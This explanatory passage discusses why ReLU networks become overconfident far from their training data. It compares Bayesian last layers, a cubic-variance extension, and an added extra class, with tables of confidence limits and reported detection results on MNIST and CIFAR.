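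For one positive input x, the units have the form max(0, x − c), with their starting points c spread evenly from zero outwards. A unit that has switched on contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². Adding up all the units between 0 and x gives

σ² · ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

where σ² sets the size of the addition. A finite set of units gives only quadratic growth, because eventually all of them are on. Here, moving further out keeps switching on new ones, and their growing number supplies the extra factor of x. A mirrored set covers negative inputs, and for several inputs the method averages the variances.

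The added random function has mean zero, so m stays the same. The standard deviation now grows like t^1.5, and the fraction inside the sigmoid shrinks like t/t^1.5, or 1/√t. Confidence therefore tends to one half for two classes and 1/K for K classes.

This decline can be slow. The table continues the example with m = 2t and adds 0.1t³ to the variance.

| Distance t | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
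|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, v = 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian, v = 5t² | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Extended, v = 5t² + 0.1t³ | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Increasing the added variance would speed up the decline but also lower confidence near the data.

The proof uses an approximation for the softmax, but the limit does not depend on it. In each random draw of the extended network, an independent random number of typical size t^1.5 is added to every class's logit, and it eventually outweighs the rest of the logit. Each draw then puts almost all the probability on one class, but every class is equally likely to be that class, so the average probability of each is 1/K. Getting close to this average takes many draws. With five draws, some class always has an average probability of about a fifth or more, even if there are a hundred classes.

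The method needs no retraining and only one additional pass through the network per prediction. It assumes that the data lie close to the origin, where the added variance is small. For inputs whose squared length is at most δ, this variance is of order δ^1.5, not δ³ as the paper's lemma states, because a single coordinate can be as large as √δ. For δ = 0.01, that is a thousandth instead of a millionth.

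When Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up test images, the extended network's confidence fell to about 1/K on all four data sets, where K is the number of classes. On MNIST, where 1/K is 0.1, the ordinary Bayesian network's confidence stayed far above that level.

They acknowledged that adding variance in the input space alone has little effect near the training data, so they added the same kind of random function to the hidden layers. There, an unfamiliar image's features may be far from those of the training images even if its pixels are not. Adding the function to the hidden layers reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST, from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100.

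These results required tuning σ² on noise images, which made confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate. Tuning on natural images instead improved detection further but made that confidence even less accurate. A single setting for each layer cannot give outliers a high variance and nearby training images a low one.

### Comparing the growth rates

For a ReLU network along a typical ray, the methods differ in what grows alongside the known classes' logits:

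| Method | Known logits | What offsets them | Limit for the known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | t | nothing | One class approaches 1 |
| Squared extra class | t | extra logit, t² | All approach 0 |
| Bayesian weights, two classes | t | standard deviation, t | Leading class settles between 1/2 and 1 |
| Cubic-variance extension | t | standard deviation, t^1.5 | All approach 1/K |

As an input moves away from the training data, the probability of the extra class approaches 1. The softmax therefore classifies the input as unfamiliar with high confidence, rather than becoming uncertain across all classes. A system that compares only the known classes would be as overconfident as it was without the extra class.

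The comparison changes for architectures whose logits grow faster. If squaring units make the known logits grow like t², the extra logit still outgrows them, because it squares the same features and so grows like t⁴. The cubic extension in input space would no longer be enough, because its standard deviation grows like t^1.5, more slowly than a mean of t². The version with hidden layers would still be enough, because its variance is also cubic in the last layer's features.

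### Inputs that are only moderately unusual

A limit at infinity doesn't determine how the network behaves at any given distance. In both worked examples, confidence rises before it falls. Rashid and colleagues tested scaled noise only at a distance of 10,000, which confirms that the extra class has the highest probability by then but doesn't show where it overtakes the others. For valid images, the ray may reach the pixel limits before that point.

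The extra class and a Bayesian last layer both rely only on the last-layer features, so both still have trouble when the features of unfamiliar inputs overlap with those of training inputs. Training on outliers can help by changing the features, but this depends on how closely the outliers resemble the inputs the network will encounter.

The "far-OOD" data in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) include ordinary images of handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, so benchmark results on "far" data may not measure the effect of distance along a ray. Perfect results on scaled noise are also weak evidence of how a method will perform on such images.

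Even a perfect measure of distance would sometimes lead to the wrong decision about whether to answer. *Exactness at Inference* tested points outside the training region of a periodic function. The training data and a formula fitted to them determined the answers at 56.3% of these points. Those points were further from the training data on average than the rest (1.16 against 0.82), and the predictions of an ensemble of networks disagreed more on them. A system that abstained based on distance or disagreement would therefore have tended to reject the points where it had enough information to answer.
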